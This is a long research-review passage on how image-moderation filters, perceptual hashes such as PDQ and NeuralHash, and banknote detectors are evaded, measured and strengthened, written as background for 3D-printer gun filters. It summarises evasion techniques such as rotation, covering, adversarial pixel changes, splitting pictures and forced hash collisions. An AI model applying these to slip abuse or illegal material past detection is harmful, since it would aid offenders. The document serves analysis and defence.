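| Noise | 2,130 | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 1,517 | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 829 | 19.0% |
| Colour changes | 160 | 3.7% |
| Added texture | 132 | 3.0% |
| Transparency and overlays | 46 | 1.1% |

In 816 of the images, the advertisers had combined at least three kinds of alteration. The changes were plain to see, which is the main difference from the laboratory work. An advertiser needs the viewer to understand the picture and read the contact details, but doesn't mind if it looks tampered with. The team searched the collection for the subtle, optimised changes that researchers study and found none. To check that their tool could detect such changes, they made 200 images designed to fool a detector published by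 Yahoo. The tool caught 196 of them, so the advertisers had probably not used the method.

Yuan and colleagues ran the 4,353 images through four detectors. Yahoo's caught 39.7%, Baidu's 35.5%, Google's 30.1% and Clarifai's 28.5%. All four missed 35.6% of the images. These rates are lower than the detectors would achieve on altered pictures in general, because the team included only images that at least one of the four had missed. The platforms had probably also removed some pictures before the team could collect them. The study is good evidence that crude alterations work often enough to be worthwhile for advertisers, but it can't show how often they fail.

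In a separate test, the team altered 250 ordinary adult pictures and submitted them to the Google and Yahoo detectors. Both detectors worked much better at some angles of rotation than at others. The team suggests that the training data included pictures at the angles the detectors handled well and none at the other angles. If so, the detectors had learned to recognise pictures at particular angles rather than at any angle.

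### Looking for the part left visible

The team's own detector, Malèna, relies on the advertiser's need to leave something recognisable. It first looks for text or a QR code, since an advertisement must tell the viewer where to go. A second network then finds and outlines each person in the picture. A third classifies each person separately, using the outline to discount the surroundings, so noise or stickers elsewhere in the picture affect the result less. This is similar to scoring a 3D model region by region to find a part with a block attached.

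On a test set of 250 altered advertisements and 250 other images, Malèna flagged 233 images, 212 of them correctly, for a precision of 91%. It caught 85% of the advertisements. Of the 38 it missed, 26 failed at the first step because the program did not detect their text. A filter for all adult pictures would have to drop that step, and would then raise the false alarms that the step prevents.

The 21 false alarms were pictures of athletes, women, hands and feet, and comic-book pages. There would have been many more if the network that judges each person had been trained with only celebrities and casually dressed women as permitted examples. Adding athletes, single body parts and items of clothing to those examples raised its AUC from 0.72 to 0.94. This is the most direct measurement in this literature of how much a detector gains from training on permitted lookalikes. A gun filter would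 need to train on lookalikes such as hinges and brackets.

Twenty-one false alarms in 250 images is a rate of 8.4%, which would have produced about 340,000 false alarms across four million images. Yet the team reported only 4,353 images from the whole search. Either the 250 images were much harder to classify than typical uploads, or the team removed false alarms by hand before counting. The 91% precision therefore can't be assumed to hold on a working platform.

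Malèna took 2.3 seconds per image on one graphics card, too slow for a busy site in 2018 without more hardware. Yuan and colleagues concede that someone who knew Malèna's design could evade it, for example by attacking the step that finds people. They also warn that their results may be specific to China, where strict censorship gives advertisers more reason to disguise pictures. They found six altered advertisements in a small check of 80,000 images on Twitter.

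Besides improving image analysis, platforms could search for variants of known images and remove the accounts that posted them. In one campaign, 1,238 of the 1,325 altered images were versions of the same picture, so a moderator who had found one could have searched for the others. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted such images, while Weibo had removed only 73 of 472 accounts.

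### Moderation services and vision-language models

Moderation services have since moved to larger models, some of which also read text in the picture. In *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026), Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues tested current services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google with about 600,000 queries. They altered pictures in seven simple ways, all involving blur, noise or colour and none designed with knowledge of the services. For each service, they used only pictures it had flagged before alteration and counted how many it accepted afterwards. This separates the effect of the alteration from disagreements about what is unsafe.

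The study tested the three services on a sample of 1,000 adult images. Three of the changes were fixed colour alterations, and in eight of the nine combinations of alteration and service, the service reversed its decision on fewer than 9% of the images. In the ninth, it did so on 44%. Adjustable changes could reverse a similar share of decisions while keeping the images moderately similar in structure to the originals, with one combination reaching 46%. The results suggest that an overall robustness figure for a service would hide its worst weakness, which is the one an evader would look for. They can't be compared with Yuan and colleagues' detection rates to measure progress, since the earlier images were chosen partly because a detector had missed them.

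Rotation and covering were not among the seven changes. The closest recent evidence on rotation concerns vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) asked these models whether a photograph was upright, upside down or on its left or right side. The table gives results for 50 photographs when the models answered without step-by-step reasoning. Angles are counter-clockwise.

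| | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |

These models recognised upright pictures almost perfectly but often confused the two sideways positions. Newer models have replaced them, so the scores may be out of date. The scores are also weak evidence about moderation, because a filter can recognise what a picture shows without identifying its orientation. A detector that ignored rotation completely would be ideal for filtering rotated images, but it would do no better than chance on this test because it would give the same answer for all four positions.

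The test matters more for a filter that tries to turn each picture upright before scoring it, since that filter has to identify the orientation. Niu and colleagues turned each picture into all four positions, asked the model for the orientation of each, subtracted the turn they had added, and took the majority answer. This raised the score of GPT-4o, an older model, from 21% to 86% on its worst position. With the same four queries, a filter could instead score all four positions and keep the highest score, without identifying the orientation. Pictures tilted by other angles would need more copies, as in the search over a grid.

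There is less recent evidence on partly covered images. Niu and colleagues cite *CAPTURe*, a 2025 test by Pothiraj and colleagues in which models had to count objects in partly hidden scenes. Accuracy dropped sharply on both real and artificial pictures. But a moderation service only has to recognise a visible object, which is easier than counting hidden ones.

### Whether robustness is improving

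Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that even the simplest version of the problem, small changes to individual pixels, remains largely unsolved after a decade of research. They write mainly about language models, but their distinction between average and worst-case failure applies directly to image filters. Newer systems may fail less often on average and still fail about as badly against the best attack. In an early example, Engstrom and colleagues' augmented CIFAR-10 network was 91% accurate under a random rotation and 59% accurate under the worst one.

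Whether the average case or the worst case matters more depends on what the evader can do. An advertiser who posts the same kind of picture thousands of times, without testing it first, faces something close to the average case, and a filter that stops most of the copies is largely effective. Someone who needs to get only one file through, and can test versions in private, is closer to the worst case. Evaders could run unlimited tests against a detector installed on their own printer.

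Rando and colleagues also consider the opposing view, that the field looks stuck only because it has moved from artificial puzzles to real attackers, who don't limit the size of their changes. The advertisers on Tieba lend this view some support, since they kept to no such limit. But Rando and colleagues doubt that researchers can defend against unlimited changes if they can't defend against limited ones.

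Some argue that companies can make failures rare enough by adding checks around a model and keeping the details secret. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but object that outsiders can no longer test the result properly. Commercial services also change without notice. If someone repeats the 2026 moderation test next year and gets lower evasion rates, the model may have become more robust, or its owner may have added a rule against those seven changes.

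## Matching altered copies of known images

Many services run a matching detector as well as classifying pictures. It checks whether an upload is a copy of a picture a moderator has already judged. *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Douze, Tolias and colleagues, 2021) describes its main uses as finding child abuse images, misinformation and unauthorised copies of copyrighted work. The paper reports that Facebook checked billions of images a day against a database of hundreds of millions.

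File hashes miss altered pictures just as they miss altered 3D models. Services therefore use a perceptual hash, a short code computed from the image so that similar images get similar codes.

### From a picture to a code

A simple perceptual hash takes four steps:

1. Shrink the picture to a small grid of grey squares.
2. Write 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others.
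3. Count the positions where this code differs from the code of a listed picture. This count is called the Hamming distance.
4. Flag the picture if the count is no higher than a threshold T.

A higher T flags more pictures because the detector counts differences. In the invented example below, the listed picture shows a mug, and a four-by-three grid of squares gives it the code 110010110010.

| Upload | Code | Differing bits | T = 2 | T = 4 |
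|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | 110010110011 | 1 | Flagged | Flagged |
| Cropped copy | 100011110111 | 4 | Missed | Flagged |
| Photograph of a jug | 010010100110 | 3 | Passed | Wrongly flagged |
| Photograph of a bicycle | 001111110110 | 6 | Passed | Passed |

No threshold gets all four right, because the jug's code is closer to the mug's than the cropped copy's is. Longer codes make such coincidences rarer. PDQ, which Facebook released in 2019, uses 256 bits. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of them on average, and PDQ's designers treat a difference of 30 or fewer as a confident match. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* gives an example in which compressing a picture changed 2 bits, shrinking it changed 10, adding noise changed 14 and trimming a narrow strip changed 18. An unrelated picture differed in 120. All four copies would match at a threshold of 30, but the example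 covers only one picture and mild changes.

### What each hash was built to tolerate

PDQ is a hash whose every step was chosen by engineers. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) says that it draws heavily on an older hash called pHash. Both use the discrete cosine transform, which describes a picture as a sum of broad and fine waves of brightness. PDQ shrinks the picture to 64 × 64 grey pixels, keeps the strengths of 256 broad waves, and writes 1 for each strength above the median. Compression, resizing and blurring mainly affect the fine waves, which the hash leaves out. Cropping or tilting a picture moves its large areas of light and dark, which changes many of the 256 strengths at once.

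Mirroring is an exception, because its effect is predictable. For a row of k pixels, numbered from 0, the transform finds the strength of wave i by multiplying pixel j by cos[π(j + ½)i/k] and adding up the results. In the mirrored row, pixel j moves to position k − 1 − j, and

cos[π(k − 1 − j + ½)i/k] = (−1)ⁱ cos[π(j + ½)i/k].

Mirroring therefore reverses the sign of every second strength and leaves the rest unchanged. Quarter turns also swap rows with columns. A service can compute the codes for all eight mirrored and quarter-turned versions from a single transform and check each of them, but it can't do the same for a tilt of a few degrees.

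Microsoft's PhotoDNA is also hand-designed. It normalises the picture, measures how sharply brightness changes from place to place, divides the result into regions and joins the measurements into one code (Prokos, 2023). This division suits resized copies, because each detail stays in the same region, but a large crop moves details into other regions.

Apple's NeuralHash computes hashes with a trained neural network. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works, using a copy of the network taken from a Mac. The network converts a picture into 128 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 128-dimensional space. Ninety-six flat boundaries cut through that space, and each bit of the hash records which side of one boundary the point lies on.

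Developers train such networks on pairs of pictures. The network learns to place a picture close to its altered copy and far from unrelated pictures, so it can learn to tolerate any change the developers include in the pairs, including crops and rotations. Apple did not publish its training data. TidBITS's *FAQ about Apple's Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) described the fuzzy matching as protection against changes of format, size or colour, most of which are not geometric.

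### What a looser threshold costs

Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested PDQ, pHash and three simpler or related hashes on ordinary photographs to evaluate client-side scanning, in which a phone checks pictures before encrypting and sending them. In each of ten runs, they put 100,000 pictures on the prohibited list, tried to disguise 1,000 of those, and used 500,000 other pictures to count false matches. Their program could read the code of any picture it submitted but couldn't see how the hash worked. It searched for faint changes in brightness that would change a picture's code enough to put it past the threshold for a match.

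The program succeeded on more than 99.9% of the pictures at all three thresholds tested for each hash. PDQ needed the most visible changes. At its loosest threshold, 73.4% of the pictures evaded detection with changes that Jain and colleagues class as imperceptible, compared with 95.3% for a simple hash called dHash.

They then estimated how many innocent pictures each threshold would flag a day on WhatsApp, whose users shared 4.5 billion pictures a day in 2017.

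| Hash | Strictest threshold | Middle | Loosest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 1 million | 130 million | 1.6 billion |
| pHash | 2 million | 104 million | 3.3 billion |
| dHash | 3 million | 106 million | 796 million |
| aHash, similar to the mug example | 175 million | 496 million | 1.1 billion |

For PDQ, the thresholds were 70, 85 and 90 bits. Loosening the threshold from 70 to 85 multiplied the false alarms by 130 but did not stop the attack.

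Even the strictest of these thresholds is much looser than the 30 bits that PDQ's designers recommend. The evasion result still applies at 30 bits, because a picture that differs from the original by more than 70 bits also differs by more than 30. The estimate of a million false alarms does not apply at 30 bits, where the number should be far lower.

The false-positive rate is hard to calculate because the codes of real pictures are not random. Photographs share features such as bright skies above dark ground, so their codes cluster. If all 256 bits were independent coin tosses, fewer than one innocent picture in ten million would come within 70 bits of any code on a list of 100,000, but Jain and colleagues measured about one in 5,000. When the list grew from 100,000 to 500,000 entries, PDQ's false-positive rate at 70 bits rose from 0.02% to 0.11%, or about five million pictures a day.

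A very loose threshold catches most disguised pictures. With 500,000 entries in the list and the loosest setting, only 3.4% of disguised pictures escaped pHash and 23.4% escaped PDQ. But at that setting pHash flagged 73% of innocent pictures even with the shorter list, so it caught disguised pictures largely because it flagged most pictures, disguised or not.

Jain and colleagues also considered adding disguised versions to the list. They made 50 versions of each of 100 pictures and found that the codes of these versions differed from one another by about as much as the threshold, so listing one version would do little to catch another.

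All of this concerns optimised changes to pixels, which take some programming skill. The experiment did not measure cropping, turning or covering.

### Apple's plan for NeuralHash

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs against a list of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) before uploading them to iCloud. Benny Pinkas, a cryptographer who reviewed the design for Apple, writes in *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection* that its purpose was to detect known illegal pictures while keeping all other photographs encrypted and private. The phone would attach an encrypted voucher to every upload. Apple could read the vouchers only after an account had passed a threshold number of matches, according to its *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary*.

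Apple in effect set two thresholds. For a single picture, the codes had to match exactly, as the blog Educated Guesswork points out, so T was zero. For an account, the initial threshold was 30 matching pictures.

Struppek and colleagues tested the extracted network on 1.28 million photographs, altering each with ordinary image-editing tools. Rotating a picture by one degree changed more than 5% of the bits on average, and mirroring it left to right changed 29%. Moderate compression changed about 2%, and varying the colour saturation changed 1% to 2%. Cutting parts out or adding black borders changed the most bits. The team suspects that Apple trained the network mainly on colour changes.

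These averages are a bigger problem when a match must be exact, because a single changed bit prevents it. Two per cent of 96 bits is about two bits. If bits changed independently, only one compressed copy in seven would keep its original code (0.98⁹⁶ ≈ 0.14). The real share may be higher, because the changes are probably concentrated in some pictures. Educated Guesswork also quotes a programmer who found that different devices can give the same picture slightly different codes. Apple could have dealt with that by listing several codes for each picture.

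Struppek and colleagues point out that someone could also split a picture into pieces, store those, and later reassemble them with no loss. Each piece would have a code unlike that of the whole picture, so checking for the whole picture's code gives no protection. Printed parts can be split in the same way.

The team also forced false matches by altering pixels, giving 90.8% of 10,000 harmless pictures the same hash as an entry on a stand-in list of dog photographs. Someone could use such matches to incriminate another person. Apple's answer, quoted by Educated Guesswork, was to check flagged pictures with a second, independent hash and then have a person look at them.

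In return for this fragility, Apple got very few accidental matches. *Apple to tune CSAM system to keep one-in-a-trillion false positive deactivation threshold* quotes a company document reporting three false matches among 100 million innocent pictures. That result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about eight in 100 million. Apple assumed a higher rate, one in a million, and aimed to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. That last figure applies to accounts, although SlashGear's *Apple CSAM Detection Failsafe System Explained* presents it as the chance of misidentifying a photo.

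The arithmetic holds up under Apple's assumptions. In a library of n innocent pictures, the expected number of false matches is λ = n/1,000,000, and if the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is

P = Σ e^(−λ) λᵏ/k!, summed over k = 30, 31, 32 and so on.

P reaches one in a trillion when λ is about 5.8, which corresponds to a library of nearly six million photographs. This fits Apple's statement that it assumed a library larger than any real one. The weak assumption is that accidental matches are independent, because people often take dozens of nearly identical photographs of one scene, and if one matches by accident, the others may too.

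An account threshold helps much less when the matching is loose. Jain and colleagues modelled an offender who sends 1,000 pictures, 100 of them illegal and disguised, and an innocent person who sends 1,000 ordinary ones. The two were about equally likely to exceed an account threshold, because the hash flagged disguised and innocent pictures at similar rates. The model assumes that the offender disguises every illegal picture.

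Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 after strong criticism and abandoned it in December 2022. The reasons it gave concerned privacy and security rather than evasion. It told Wired that companies could protect children without combing through personal data. In a 2023 letter to Heat Initiative, a campaign group, it argued that scanning private iCloud storage would create openings for data thieves and could lead to wider surveillance.

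### A contest with a million pictures

Facebook's 2021 Image Similarity Challenge tested copy detection against much heavier edits. Entrants received a million reference pictures and a final set of 50,000 query pictures. Of the queries, 10,000 were altered copies of references. The other 40,000 had no match, to reflect real platforms, where most uploads don't match a known picture.

Software made about 60% of the altered copies by combining up to six changes. These included crops, rotations, mirroring, filters, added text or emoji, screenshots of a social media app, and pasting the picture onto an unrelated background. Eleven human editors made the rest. The organisers told the editors to make matching difficult but keep the source recognisable, which is similar to the condition for a use-preserving transformation.

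The contest had two tracks. In the descriptor track, each entry had to reduce every picture to a set of at most 256 numbers, and the organisers compared pictures only by the distance between their sets. In the matching track, entrants could compare pictures however they liked.

Both tracks used a measure called micro-average precision. The scorer sorts an entrant's claimed matches for all queries into one list, the most confident first, and works down it. If p(i) is the share of correct claims among the first i, and Δr(i) is the share of all true copies that claim i adds, then

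μAP = Σ p(i) Δr(i).

A perfect entry scores 1. A confident wrong claim lowers p(i) for everything below it, so it costs more than a hesitant one.

The organisers' own methods scored at most 0.37 on an earlier, easier set of queries. Schlauch's *Meet the winners of the Image Similarity Challenge* reports final winning scores of 0.8329 in the matching track and 0.6354 in the descriptor track. A team called TitanShield2 scored 0.7418 in the descriptor track but was not eligible for a prize because it couldn't release its code.

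Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues (2022), in *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge*, found that pictures pasted onto unrelated ones were generally the hardest to match. Severe crops were also hard, especially when combined with changes to individual pixels. Rotation and mirroring mostly had little effect, but a few entries did badly on them, probably because their developers had left these edits out of the training data. Each further edit reduced accuracy by more than the one before it.

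Pictures optimised to fool particular networks caused entrants relatively little trouble, unlike in the work of Jain and colleagues. The organisers had built them against different networks from those the entrants used, and many entries combined several networks. An attacker who could query an entry directly would probably have done better.

Many of the confident false matches paired two photographs of the same object or face taken from slightly different positions. Neither photograph is a copy of the other, though a person might well call them the same picture. Faces were harder than other subjects for every entry.

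### Matching parts of pictures

A single code for a whole picture mixes the copied part with everything around it, as the distance histogram D2 mixes a bracket with an attached block. The best entries for matching dealt with this by comparing regions of the pictures.

The winning team, VisionForce, cut both the query and the reference picture into regions. Some were fixed crops, and others came from a network trained to find pasted pictures. The program compared the whole query with each region of the reference, then the whole reference with each region of the query, and kept the highest similarity. If the query is a crop of the reference, it should resemble one of the reference's regions. If someone has pasted the reference into a larger scene, one region of the query should resemble the whole reference.

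VisionForce still found the source image about half the time when cropping had left only 6% to 12% of its area, and about 80% of the time when the source covered less than a fifth of a composite picture.

The third-placed team also matched small local details, such as corners and patches of texture, with an older method called SIFT. Its program looked for many matching details in two pictures and checked that a single change of position and scale could explain them. SeungKee Jeon's entry, described in *2nd Place Solution to Facebook AI Image Similarity Challenge Matching Track* (2021), compared whole pictures instead of regions. He placed the two pictures side by side and trained a network to judge whether one came from the other. This method scored 0.8291. Comparing all 50,000 queries with a million references this way would take 50 billion judgements, so he first used an ordinary descriptor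 to find likely candidates.

Region matching needs a lot of storage. Papakipos and colleagues put the winning method's memory at about 900 GB for the million references, compared with 1 GB for a descriptor entry. That is about 900 kilobytes per picture, which is larger than many photograph files. At that rate, a list of 200 million pictures would need about 180 terabytes. Much of this comes from running 33 networks on each whole picture, so a practical version could be much smaller.

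Computing time is another constraint. Douze and colleagues timed three of their own methods. A simple hand-designed descriptor took 0.55 milliseconds per picture on a 40-thread processor, a learned descriptor for the whole picture took 23 milliseconds on a graphics processor, and one based on local details took 150 milliseconds on another. At that speed, processing a billion uploads a day would keep about 1,700 graphics processors busy, not counting the search for matches. The local method was particularly good at severe crops and cluttered scenes, but its overall score was barely higher than the learned whole-picture method's, 0.372 against 0.364.

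Comparing regions also creates more false matches, partly because it involves more comparisons, as with 3D models. In addition, thousands of harmless posts may use the same background, logo or meme template as one prohibited picture. The region match would be correct, but the shared region would not be what made the picture prohibited.

Score normalisation reduces accidental matches. The program also compares each query with a separate collection of unrelated pictures, and subtracts a multiple of the query's similarity to a close match in that collection from its original match score. A plain sunset that resembles thousands of others then needs a much stronger match before the program flags it. Normalisation raised the learned whole-picture descriptor's overall score from 0.165 to 0.364.

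Even so, the number of false matches grows with the list. Douze and colleagues describe a detector that finds 6,000 of the 10,000 copies and returns 1,500 false matches, so 80% of its matches are right. If the list were ten times as long and there were no more true copies to find, it would return 15,000 false matches, and only 29% of its matches would be right. Large platforms therefore act only on very confident matches and accept that they will miss many altered copies.

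### Recent hashes

Copy detection has improved since the challenge, at least for video. DrivenData reports that the best entry for matching in a later competition, which used data from Meta, scored 0.9153, compared with a baseline of 0.4411. Video is easier in one respect, because each file has many frames to match.

*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) introduced DinoHash, a learned hash, and tested it on a million AI-generated pictures. DinoHash withstood common alterations much better than NeuralHash. Its false-positive rate was too small to measure, so the researchers estimated it with a formula. Such estimates may be unreliable, because PDQ's measured rate differed from its calculated one.

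In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen existing hashes without retraining them. Before a picture goes online, their system, DualShield, makes faint changes to it that move its code away from the edge of the matching range. To decide whether an upload matches a reference image, the system uses randomized smoothing, which adds noise to both images and takes a vote over repeated comparisons. Across eight learned hashes, the average success rate of attackers with full knowledge of the system fell from 98.6% to 11.8%. For attackers without access to the hash's internal workings, it fell from 20.6% to 1.3%.

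These are large improvements against adaptive attacks, but the first part of the system works only for someone who controls a picture before publication, such as a news agency or a copyright owner. Only the voting would apply to abuse images that offenders made and circulated before any service had seen them.

The voting also provides a certificate that no change smaller than R = σΦ⁻¹(p) can break the match, where σ is the strength of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the share of votes for a match, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Sun and colleagues report an R of about 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour picture, that is about a fifth of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. The certificate does not cover crops, rotations or other geometric changes. Sun and colleagues tested those separately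 and found that some hashes became less tolerant of ordinary alterations as they became more resistant to attacks.

### How many uploaders disguise their pictures

Operators can reply that these tests exaggerate the problem, because most people who upload known material don't try to disguise it. Meta AI's *Detecting manipulated images* says that the organisers deliberately made the challenge copies harder to detect than those the company typically sees. Douze and colleagues add that the vast majority of practical cases don't need the computationally intensive methods that such a contest favours. Simple hashes clearly catch a great deal, and the winning scores don't measure the share of copies that platforms find.

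Some alterations are deliberate. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019) describes how people spread material from the Christchurch terrorist attack of March 2019 in large numbers after making minor changes to avoid exact file matching. A perceptual hash may have caught many of those versions, since the changes only had to defeat exact matching, a much weaker check. Douze and colleagues call copy detection "inherently adversarial", because a user whose upload fails knows at once and can alter the picture and try again.

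Neither Meta nor Douze and colleagues report how many uploads are disguised, and a count based on detected copies would be too low because it would miss the disguises that worked. A platform could get a better estimate by running a slow region-matching system on a random sample of uploads that its ordinary hash had not flagged. The local method that Douze and colleagues timed would take one graphics processor about 42 hours to process a million pictures, not counting the search.

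## Banknote detection, where the object is made to be recognised

Central banks design the banknotes that their filters have to recognise. They print marks on the notes that machines can detect, and they supply manufacturers with software that detects banknotes. The detector therefore doesn't have to rely on a picture's general appearance to identify money.

Work on banknote detection began with colour copiers. According to Currency News, a trade publication, the central banks of the G10, a group of eleven large economies, set up a study group on copiers and scanners in the early 1990s. It grew into the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which has 36 member central banks and note printers, according to its *About CBCDG*.

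Banknotes already had fine line patterns that produced visible distortions in low-resolution copies. Steven Murdoch (2006) writes in *Software detection of banknote images* that these patterns do not work against modern high-resolution equipment. Copier makers therefore added a detector to their machines.

In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, identified the pattern that colour copiers use to recognise banknotes, and named it the EURion constellation. *Software Detection of Currency* (Murdoch, 2004) reproduces his description of five small circles in a fixed arrangement, usually yellow but sometimes green or orange. Designers work the circles into the artwork as musical notes on the £20 note, stars on the euro and zeros on the $20 bill, according to a 2004 news report reposted on the Cryptography mailing list.

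Five points have ten distances between them. If someone turns a note and a scanner enlarges it by a factor m, every distance d becomes md, so the ratio of any two distances stays the same:

md₁ / md₂ = d₁ / d₂.

A detector that checks these ratios can recognise the constellation at any angle, and at any size that leaves the circles visible. Manufacturers have not published their method, so copiers may work differently. But the central banks could choose a pattern that is easy to check and that harmless pictures are unlikely to contain by chance.

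### The detector in image editors

Image editors use a different detector, the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS). Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reported that Adobe had included it in Photoshop CS the previous October. Central banks offered the code free, and a Federal Reserve spokeswoman cited confidentiality agreements when she declined to say how many companies used it. *The Convergence of Anti-Counterfeiting and Computer Security* (Murdoch and Laurie, 2004) also lists Paint Shop Pro, Hewlett-Packard's printer drivers and Canon's scanner software. Digimarc, a watermarking company, wrote the code, and even the companies that built it into their products could not see how it worked.

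In 2004 Murdoch tested the detector by automatically generating images and recording which ones the software blocked. The EURion constellation was neither necessary nor sufficient for detection. The overall mix of colours did not explain the results either, since the software blocked one image and accepted another with the same mix. The detector did not need the whole note, and it responded more strongly to some areas of it than to others. It still recognised part of a £20 note after slight rotation, moderate enlargement or reduction, and a little stretching. The tests covered only the 2004 software, and later versions may behave differently.

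Currency News describes a digital watermark, a faint signal that designers embed in a note's artwork, as the heart of the CDS. Digimarc's contract with the central banks runs until the end of 2029. The details are secret, but a textbook watermark shows why an added signal makes recognition so much easier. Take a secret sequence w₁ to wₙ in which every entry is +1 or −1. The designer makes the picture slightly lighter where the entry is +1 and slightly darker where it is −1. The detector then computes

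c = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / √n,

where xᵢ is the brightness at point i, measured from the average and scaled so that its standard deviation is 1. In an unmarked picture the terms mostly cancel, leaving c between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. A mark of strength a raises c by about a√n. With 10,000 points and a mark a tenth as strong as the ordinary variation, marked pictures average about 10. A threshold of 6 would then flag about one unmarked picture in a billion and miss about one marked picture in 30,000.

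Real pictures give worse results, because neighbouring points have similar brightness and printing blurs the mark. The detector must also line up its sequence with the picture, so angle and scale still matter. But the designer can strengthen the mark until the detector separates marked from unmarked pictures well. The designer of a gun filter can't do this and must rely on existing differences in shape between prohibited and lawful parts.

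Murdoch found that the detector quickly blocked unaltered notes and accepted other pictures, but took several seconds longer over borderline ones. He suggested, from these delays, that it runs a series of tests and keeps a running score. The software blocks the picture if the score passes an upper limit and opens it if the score falls below a lower one. Otherwise it runs a slower and presumably more accurate test. A gun filter could save computing time in the same way, since most print jobs look nothing like a gun part.

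Murdoch could not produce a false positive, and concluded that the detector's designers preferred missing some banknotes to blocking harmless pictures. Adobe said it had rejected earlier versions because they produced too many false positives. The central banks can tolerate missing some notes because the CDS is only one of several layers of protection, according to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A shopkeeper can still notice bad paper or a missing hologram, whereas nobody routinely inspects a gun part after it is printed at home.

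A detector can block lawful work even when it recognises a banknote correctly. In The Register's *Adobe anti-counterfeiting code trips up kosher users* (2004), the graphic designer Jason Sheldon said he had the Bank of England's written permission to reproduce banknotes, but Photoshop still stopped him. The detector had no information about his permission. A licensed gunmaker could have the same problem with a printer filter.

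### How far the comparison holds

There are few banknote designs to protect. Even if each of the group's 36 members had 20 designs in use, there would be only 720. New ones appear only when a central bank issues them. Fabbaloo's *3D Printing's Rule 34* (2011) discussed the photocopier precedent and predicted that similar limits on 3D printers would fail because there are far more kinds of contraband object than of contraband paper. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in *Stop New York's Attack on 3D Printing* (2026) that guns are not "a highly specific design like paper currency", and argues that an unlimited number of designs can perform a gun's few mechanical functions.

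EFF is right about what people could design, but a filter first has to deal with what they print. If most home gunmakers download a few popular designs, a modest but regularly updated library could cover much of what they print. Columbia's test with 28 designs suggests that software can recognise parts in its library after simple changes to their files.

Each banknote also has one issuer, who wants machines to recognise it and can put a mark on every new note. The mark doesn't help machines recognise notes printed without it. In a 2004 trial reported in Network World and excerpted in The E-Sylum's *Anti-Counterfeiting Software* (2004), Photoshop recognised several recent designs but not some older ones. *Detection and Deterrence of Counterfeiting of Valuable Documents* (2004) proposed going further by redesigning banknotes and printing equipment together.

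Gun designs come from many people, and those who publish them want printers to accept the designs, so a filter can't rely on these publishers to add a mark or leave one in place. The obstacle is their motive rather than the technology. For owners of 3D designs who do want protection, the law firm Finnegan describes a proposal by Treatstock, a design-sharing platform, to let designers embed watermarks in their files, and a system from the Danish company REAL ID that encrypts a design and checks the user's rights online before printing.

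A printer that accepted only approved files would not need gun designers to cooperate. It would also stop people from printing their own designs without permission, which would defeat much of the purpose of owning a 3D printer.

The number of manufacturers matters because each one has to install the detector. Weinberg argues that anti-counterfeiting software works, to the extent it does, because a few companies make most paper printers and discourage users from modifying them. Desktop 3D printers descend from open-source machines, and their owners expect to be able to modify them. *3D Printer Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026) compares gun filters to digital rights management, another attempt to stop general-purpose computers from doing particular things.

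The consumer market may still be concentrated enough for a filter installed by a few manufacturers to reach many buyers by default. *Harris County District Attorney Sean Teare Calls on Manufacturers of 3D Printers*, from the Harris County District Attorney's Office, describes a joint letter from prosecutors to Creality, Bambu Lab and Flashforge, which it calls the most popular manufacturers. Weinberg's objection would still apply to anyone who replaced the software.

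Open-source software caused the same difficulty for banknote detection. One proposal, on which consultation closed in December 2003, would have required counterfeit deterrence in any product sold in the European Union that could process images for counterfeiting. Murdoch and Laurie pointed out that closed detection code could not go into programs under the GPL, a common open-source licence, and that users could remove the detection code if it was open. They also asked which programs the rule would cover, since even a general programming language can process images. But they accepted that removable code might not matter if the aim was only to prevent casual counterfeiting.

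A counterfeit note has to resemble the original closely, including in size, and this is probably its largest difference from a printed part. Murdoch and Laurie describe the counterfeiter's aim as the cheapest fake that will pass a first inspection, usually by someone with little time or equipment. U(x), the set of objects that serve the same purpose, is therefore small for a banknote. A gun part only has to work, so its outer surface can change wherever it does not have to fit or bear a load.

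The same difference gives paper printers an option besides refusing a job. The report on the Cryptography mailing list describes work at Hewlett-Packard on printers that would detect colours close to those of banknotes and shift them visibly. After a false alarm, the user would get a slightly wrong colour instead of no print. A comparable change to a 3D-printed part could ruin it, and might make a lawful bracket or prosthetic dangerous.

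### Casual and expert offenders

Weinberg notes that people often cite banknote detection as a successful model for 3D printers. Fabbaloo's *EFF Criticizes Proposed US Laws Mandating Software Controls on 3D Printers* says the precedent might understandably appeal to legislators, but rejects it because a banknote has a fixed design and weapon components do not.

Schwaar (2026), in *Lawmakers vs. Logic*, also opposes gun filters, but acknowledges that currency detection was only meant to stop the least skilled counterfeiters. She accepts that a gun filter might similarly discourage naive users, although she expects more sophisticated ones to get around it. If a filter is meant only to discourage naive users, an expert getting around it does not show that it has failed.

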